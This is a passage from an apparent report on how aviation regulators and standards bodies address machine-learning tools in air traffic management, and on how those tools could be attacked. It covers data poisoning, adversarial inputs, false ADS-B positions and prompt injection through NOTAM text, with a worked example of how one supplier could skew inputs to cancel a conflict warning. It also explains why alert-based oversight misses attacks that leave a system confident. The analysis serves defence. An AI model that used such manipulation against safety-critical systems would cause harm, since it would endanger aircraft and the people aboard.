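On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first step towards turning this guidance into formal regulatory material. The notice proposes "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, and the public had three months to comment.

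The proposal would apply the same structure to aircraft, air traffic systems and other areas, but the amount of evidence required would depend on the AI's authority and the possible harm. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects. EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system could be, and that certified systems could not keep learning during operation. Developers could still retrain a model offline and release it through a controlled change.

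The data provisions follow the same steps as the Concept Paper. Organisations would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, trace where the data came from and keep their data sets independent of each other. Once the tool is in service, they would have to measure its performance, detect deviations and keep records that investigators could use.

EASA described robustness tests of performance and behaviour outside the intended domain. It told Halldale that the challenges were unintended behaviour, transparency, uncertain outcomes, changing performance and unfamiliar data. An attack could cause several of these, but EASA didn't list attacks separately. It still has a strong reason to cover them, because it aims to respond to the AI Act, and the relevant part of the Act names poisoning and adversarial examples. A specification that required tests only for accidental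 disturbances would not address that part.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to the role that the framework could give AI. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position conflicts with Level 2, where the AI carries out some decisions itself. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. A strict reading of that view would exclude most neural networks, whereas EASA asks for explanations that suit the user and doesn't expect a controller to follow every calculation.

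The association also wants developers to use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent, and it opposes commercial use of the data by manufacturers. A strict consent rule could make it harder to collect enough radio recordings or flight data, including data on the rare situations that a model most needs to learn. CAE, a company that trains pilots and builds simulators, gave Halldale a more favourable account of the requirements, describing them as high-level, independent of particular technologies and meant to support the adoption of AI.

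EASA planned a follow-up notice for 2026 to connect the generic framework with the existing rules for each area of aviation. The notice had apparently not appeared by early September, when an EASA paper listed the agency's recent AI documents without it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), published the same week, described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular areas.

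The generic specifications have little force without the follow-up. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 14 regulations to amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment, controller licensing and information security. Until those amendments exist, a developer can follow the proposal voluntarily, but a national authority can't treat it as law.

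### Reinforcement learning, optimization and Level 3

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a draft of Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Many experimental separation agents, including SafeDQN, use reinforcement learning, so Issue 02 did not fully cover them.

A reinforcement learning agent learns from a simulator instead of a fixed set of records, so data management for it includes showing that the simulated scenarios represent real traffic. If every simulated aircraft follows its route perfectly, the agent won't learn what to do when a pilot turns late, no matter how many flights it trains on. Similarly, an agent that never encounters a false position in training has no reason to learn to cope with an attack that introduces one.

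Symbolic AI draws conclusions from stored logic or knowledge. EASA distinguishes it from ordinary software, in which engineers write out every rule. The category may still be wide, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes "search and optimisation methods" in it. The roadmap also lists flow management and conflict resolution as uses of AI in air traffic, so a planning tool might count as AI in Europe even if it used optimization rather than a trained model.

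The draft also contains two ideas for overseeing Level 3 systems, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. With "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. This works poorly against an attack that leaves the system confident in a wrong answer, because the system won't raise one. With "delegated oversight", an independent system watches instead of a person. This system resembles the run-time monitors that engineers already propose, so it too would need its own data source to detect false positions.

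EASA also proposes to consider safety gains when setting assurance levels. Normally, regulators look only at the harm a system could do if it failed. Under the draft, if a developer showed that an AI system made operations safer overall, a board within EASA could lower the system's assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, because rejecting an imperfect conflict detector may leave controllers with no detector. But developers would probably measure the benefit in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare or absent, so a tool that is easy to fool could still qualify for the lower level.

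The draft would also let developers gather evidence by running a tool in "shadow", where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output. For a traffic forecast, this also prevents the tool from changing the traffic it predicts.

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic management

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes strict duties on "high-risk" AI, but it affects air traffic tools only indirectly. Its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that the Commission must "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it adopts rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and drones.

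The Commission must "take into account" the requirements, which is weaker than having to "apply" them, so it can adapt them to aviation. This duty does not fall on the company that builds a conflict detector. EASA's proposal is meant to supply the technical content for the future rules.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the requirement most relevant to attacks. High-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their life. They must withstand errors and faults, for example by having a backup, and resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their output or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

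Article 15 is more specific than anything in the FAA's Roadmap, but it doesn't specify an attack strength, test method or acceptable failure rate. The word "unauthorised" also leaves a gap, because an airline with permission to submit schedules could send false ones without being an outsider in the usual sense.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning is influenced by its own earlier output. A traffic forecasting model has this problem when planners act on its forecasts and developers then retrain it on the altered traffic. EASA's ban on learning during operation would not remove the problem, because offline retraining uses the same altered records.

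The EU changed the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval in June. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time.

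The Omnibus does not seem to have removed the link between the AI Act and aviation law. The Commission's original proposal would have extended the duty in Article 108 to further areas, such as aerodromes and controller licensing. In September, after the Omnibus had entered into force, EASA still described Article 108 as the way the AI Act amends aviation law. The postponed dates have little direct effect on air traffic tools, whose requirements depend on aviation rules that are not yet finished, but they may reduce the pressure to finish those rules quickly.

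### Part-IS and the likelihood of an attack

The European rules that come closest to covering attacks on air traffic tools today are Part-IS, two EU regulations on information security in aviation, not on AI. They are binding and took effect in October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the organisation (Akyurek, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*). EASA (2023) lists air traffic service providers among those affected, and for them the date was 22 February 2026.

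Part-IS requires each organisation to run an information security management system. The organisation must identify which systems and data an attacker could reach, including through suppliers and partners, and assess how an attack could affect safety. It must then reduce unacceptable risks, detect incidents and report serious ones to the authority. An organisation can ask for an exemption if it poses no security risk to aviation safety, but an air traffic provider would find that very hard to show.

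Attacks are hard to assess partly because their likelihood is hard to rate. EASA's guidance for manufacturers and some other organisations, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), also addresses this problem. Safety engineers start with the harm and set a target for how often a successful attack may occur. Security specialists estimate how likely a successful attack is with the current protections, and how uncertain that estimate is. The two groups add protections and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable. The rules for air traffic providers have almost the same structure, so those providers could use this method too.

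Suppose a provider wants attacks to cause no more than one uncorrected missed conflict in 10 million hours. If controllers notice 99% of the conflicts that a manipulated detector misses, the target for successful attacks is

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{1-0.99}=10^{-5}\text{ per hour}$$

or about one every 11 years. If the same false data also reach the controllers' screens and they notice only half of the conflicts, the target becomes one in 5 million hours, or about 570 years. The calculation shows how much an independent data source is worth. But nobody can measure an attack rate that low, and the rate could change overnight if a hostile group took an interest, so the security estimate remains a judgement.

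Part-IS defines information security partly in terms of authenticity, so it arguably covers a false ADS-B message even when nobody has broken into a network. But Part-IS doesn't specify how to test a neural network, so a provider could list adversarial inputs as a threat and add a radar check without ever finding out how easily the model can be fooled. Learning assurance would provide that test, but it isn't yet binding.

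### Approving a planning tool and a separation tool

Europe introduced common approval rules for air traffic ground equipment in 2023. Delegated Regulation 2023/1768 provides three approval routes, and which one applies depends on what the equipment does, whether or not it uses AI.

EASA must certify equipment that controllers use to communicate with pilots, or that helps them separate aircraft or prevent collisions. An approved manufacturer can issue a declaration of design compliance for equipment that sends or receives navigation, communication or surveillance signals, such as a radar. Most other equipment, including flow management tools, needs only a statement of compliance, which the air traffic provider can normally issue itself. In December 2025 EASA proposed updates to the technical specifications for all three routes, separately from its work on AI.

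Even when the equipment has been approved, Regulation 2017/373 requires the provider to assess the change to its operation and notify its authority, which may review the assessment. An air traffic control provider must argue that the change is safe. An organisation that supplies only flow management must show that its service will behave as specified, and the control centres that rely on it deal with the safety consequences.

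The table applies these rules to two imaginary tools. One, like SMART, recommends reroutes hours ahead. The other warns controllers of conflicts and suggests a turn.

| | Planning tool | Separation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Likely AI level | 1B | 1B, or 2A if it sends the turn itself |
| Equipment approval (binding) | Statement of compliance, normally from the provider | Certificate from EASA |
| Assessment of the change (binding) | Evidence that the service behaves as specified | Argument that air traffic control remains safe |
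| Information security (binding) | Part-IS | Part-IS |
| Learning assurance (guidance) | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Concept Paper Issue 02; draft Issue 03 if it uses reinforcement learning |
| AI specifications (proposed) | NPA 2025-07 | NPA 2025-07, within its limit on criticality |

The stricter treatment of the separation tool makes sense because a controller has only minutes to notice an error. EASA can also ask for robustness evidence during certification, using the Concept Paper as a starting point, although no binding rule yet requires a test with adversarial inputs.

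The planning tool could pass with much less outside scrutiny. Its provider would issue the statement of compliance, and the authority might decide not to review the change. That is reasonable for a tool that affects one airport, but a tool that planned traffic for the whole continent could overload many sectors at once. Most of that tool's protection against manipulated data would depend on how seriously the provider took its Part-IS analysis, and on whether the control centres asked how a wrong forecast would affect their traffic.

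## What do technical standards and other authorities require?

Aviation rules often state only the required result, for example that software must be suitable for its intended use. Industry committees write technical standards that describe how to achieve it. A standard has no legal force by itself, but a regulator can accept it as a "means of compliance". A company that follows an accepted standard doesn't have to negotiate its whole method with the regulator.

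EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, the aircraft software standard. EASA does so under the standard's European number, ED-12C, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and the FAA does so in an advisory circular. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer argue that machine learning needs a similar shared standard. Without one, manufacturers might have to certify each product twice, and the cost could keep the technology out of aircraft.

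For now, companies have to agree with regulators on the evidence one project at a time. Collins Aerospace did this with the FAA for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a function whose failure would have little effect on safety, so both sides could concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs.

### The draft standard for machine learning

A standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe may fill this role. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it through a joint committee set up in 2019. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee first reviewed whether the existing standards for aircraft and ground systems suited machine learning.

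ED-324 covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes the standard's basic unit, the "machine learning constituent", as one or more models together with the data processing they need. For the sector model, the constituent would include the program that turns flight plans and weather reports into 200 numbers, so a mistake in that program would count as a fault in the constituent even if the model's weights were perfect.

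Engineers first analyze the whole system's hazards by conventional methods and derive requirements for the constituent. They then follow a W-shaped process like EASA's. Existing standards still apply to the last step, in which engineers implement the trained model in software and hardware. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, separate software and hardware tests can't show that the installed model behaves like the trained one, so engineers have to check this after integration.

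The first issue will exclude a lot:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and the model can't keep learning in service.
- Developers can't use it if a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The limit is level C for aircraft software, which corresponds to "major" failures, and assurance level 3 or SWAL 2 for ground software.
- It leaves out information security and human factors.

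A forecasting model like AeroSense could fit within these limits because it learns from recorded traffic with known outcomes. SafeDQN would not, because it uses reinforcement learning. VizADS-B probably wouldn't either, because it learns to reconstruct genuine traffic without labelled examples. EASA's 2025 proposal also includes unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, so ED-324 alone would not provide a method for everything EASA intends to cover.

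The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on reinforcement learning and example uses are due in June 2027.

### What the regulators want from it

Neither EASA nor the FAA has promised to accept ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried about the delay because it wanted to use the standard in its AI rules. EASA also insisted that the standard continue to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft.

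More fundamentally, the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that it expects developers to turn into requirements: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness.

Sensitivity, the change in a model's output when its input changes, is the most relevant to attacks, but developers who measure it by changing one input at a time will miss the kind of combined change that fools the linear sector model. A model that is easy to fool could therefore meet a requirement that doesn't specify testing the worst combination of changes.

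### Safety standards and security standards

Developers of ground software already have separate standards for safety and security. RTCA's safety standard, *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (DO-278A, 2011), lists objectives for showing that software is dependable enough for a safety-related use. EUROCAE published the European counterpart under the same title (ED-109A, 2012). EUROCAE's security standard, *Process Standard for Security Certification and Declaration of ATM ANS Ground Systems* (ED-205A, 2022), gives a process for assessing whether a ground system is secure enough, including how an attack could affect safety and operations.

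EASA's *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material* (2023) includes both ED-109A and ED-205A as optional aids. It applies to equipment that EASA certifies or whose manufacturer declares that the design complies. EASA explains software assurance as a way to make it unlikely that "development errors" will contribute to failures. For security, EASA asks for at least one of four groups of measures: isolating systems, authenticating users and messages, keeping security and configuration records, and protecting interfaces.

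Consider three ways in which a conflict detector that uses ADS-B could miss a conflict:

1. A programmer confuses feet with metres. This is a development error, which the safety standard is meant to prevent.
2. An intruder breaks into the network and replaces the model's weights. Authentication and isolation are meant to prevent this.
3. Someone broadcasts false but plausible positions that the model handles badly. The program works as its developers wrote it, and nobody has broken into the network. A check of data integrity would find that the message arrived exactly as the attacker sent it.

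EASA's text partly covers the third case. Its measures for interfaces include addressing "security threats on internal and external interfaces", which is broad enough to include a false ADS-B message. EASA also recommends analysing every way the equipment's output could be wrong, such as being missing, late or reversed. If engineers can't identify the exact nature of a failure, they should assume the worst credible effect. They would therefore have to consider a missed conflict even if they hadn't thought of an attack.

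The analysis is weaker on likelihood. EASA suggests taking failure rates from similar equipment already in use, but those rates are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. In this text, EASA also doesn't ask anyone to try to fool the software. A manufacturer could meet the security minimum with authentication and support the software's safety with tests on ordinary traffic, and still not know how the model responds to an adversarial input.

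A vulnerable model could count as a development error if its developers had made resistance to attack a requirement. ED-324 leaves out information security, though it would be an obvious place to ask for such a requirement. EUROCAE's summary of ED-205A doesn't mention machine learning. If a company assigned ED-324 to its machine learning engineers and ED-205A to its security specialists, each group could reasonably assume that the other was testing the model against attacks.

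The committee behind ED-324 has begun to work on this problem. In July 2025 it approved a subgroup on information security for AI in aircraft and air traffic systems, whose planned work includes analyzing the gaps. EUROCAE lists a report on these concerns as a draft, also due on 31 December 2026. Judging by its title, the report will assess the concerns rather than set objectives for developers to meet.

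### A European standard that names the attacks

*Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft standard from Europe's general standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, addresses attacks much more directly. It is meant to help companies meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion, with measures to prevent, detect and respond to each attack, resolve its effects and limit the damage. If someone poisoned a traffic forecast's training data, for example, the developers could go back to an earlier model while they removed the false records and retrained.

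The draft also has clauses on testing for poisoning and evasion, including what the tester should assume about the attacker's knowledge and what result is acceptable. A requirement such as "no single supplier can cancel a warning" is testable only if the developers also state how much the supplier could falsify each input. A supplier that controls 20 of the sector model's 200 inputs can lower the score by only 0.1 if it changes each by 0.1, but by 1.0 if it changes each by 1, which is enough to cancel a warning that scored 0.3.

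Some of the draft's definitions fit air traffic better than others. An "adversarial example" involves a small change to a typical input, so the term might not cover a ghost aircraft. "Model evasion" is not limited to small changes and would cover it. The draft includes prompt injection through data, but only when the hidden text contains instructions. That describes some of Brooker's attacks on NOTAM readers, but a false statement that a runway has reopened is not obviously an instruction. It may fit better under data poisoning, which the draft defines to include corrupting data that a model uses in operation.

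The standard would not guarantee security. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk, and lets a provider replace a measure that is not reasonably attainable with an alternative that the provider justifies in its documentation. Like the Act, the draft focuses on "unauthorized third parties", so it has the same gap in covering authorised users who send false data.

Aviation doesn't seem to use prEN 18282 yet, and no aviation regulator appears to have accepted the draft as a means of compliance. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public comment period, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. High-risk systems directly under the AI Act are presumed to comply if they follow a standard that the EU has officially listed. Air traffic tools come under aviation law instead, so their developers would not get this main legal benefit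 even after the standard is published.

EASA could still draw on the draft standard, prEN 18282. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency follows the work of the committee that wrote it, and CEN-CENELEC allows its use for systems that are not high-risk. A developer could use ED-324 to build the model and prEN 18282 to test it against attacks, but would have to work out how to combine the two.

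### ICAO, Singapore and the UK

ICAO sets international standards, and its member states either adopt them in their own rules or notify ICAO of any differences. Its security standards already require states to ensure that critical aviation systems and data are protected from unlawful interference. ICAO has no equivalent standard for machine learning in air traffic management.

In *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), Singapore and Thailand asked ICAO to start work on guidance. Canada, China and South Korea co-sponsored the paper, which lists demand forecasting and conflict detection as current uses of AI by air traffic organisations. It also warns that different national practices could undermine global air traffic management. For example, if one country's forecasting tool sends traffic into another country's airspace, the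 second country has an interest in how the first tested the tool.

Singapore proposed a worldwide study of AI in aviation, followed by a circular or manual on using AI where safety is critical. Its list of concerns included accountability and dependence on automation but not deliberate attacks on models. The paper does recommend that the guidance draw on good practice in information security.

ICAO's 2025 Assembly responded cautiously. According to ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025), some states considered a regulatory framework premature, and the committee warned against being too prescriptive at this stage. It also decided not to name AI or any other technology in its resolution on innovation, so the text would not need frequent changes. ICAO's staff were starting a study of how AI might develop in aviation, and several expert groups were already discussing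 AI. According to Belshaw's *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)* (2026), one of those discussions was about using AI to support safety intelligence. That is a different task from assessing whether an AI tool is safe.

The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law after leaving the EU, so the Civil Aviation Authority oversees changes to air traffic systems in much the same way as its European counterparts. If NATS introduced a conflict detector, it would have to specify how it would monitor the service afterwards. The regulation also requires protection against cyber threats, but doesn't mention adversarial inputs. The EU adopted Part-IS and the AI Act after the UK left, and neither is part of UK law. The UK seems to have no binding requirement specifically for machine learning in air traffic control.

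The table compares the four authorities. "General rules" are those that apply whether or not a system uses AI.

| Authority | Binding? | Covers ground systems? | Names adversarial attack? | Demands monitoring after deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | General rules are; the AI Roadmap is not | General rules do; the Roadmap is mainly about aircraft | Not in the Roadmap | Yes for aircraft; ground systems need yearly security assessments |
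| EASA | General rules are; the AI guidance and the 2025 proposal are not | Yes | In the AI guidance, but not in the binding aviation rules | Yes, in both the general rules and the AI guidance |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority | General rules are; no binding AI rules for air traffic control appear to exist | Yes | No; general rules cover cyber threats | Yes, when a provider changes its system |
| ICAO | Standards bind states unless they notify a difference; none is specific to machine learning | Yes, through general standards | No; general standards cover unlawful interference | Only through general safety management |
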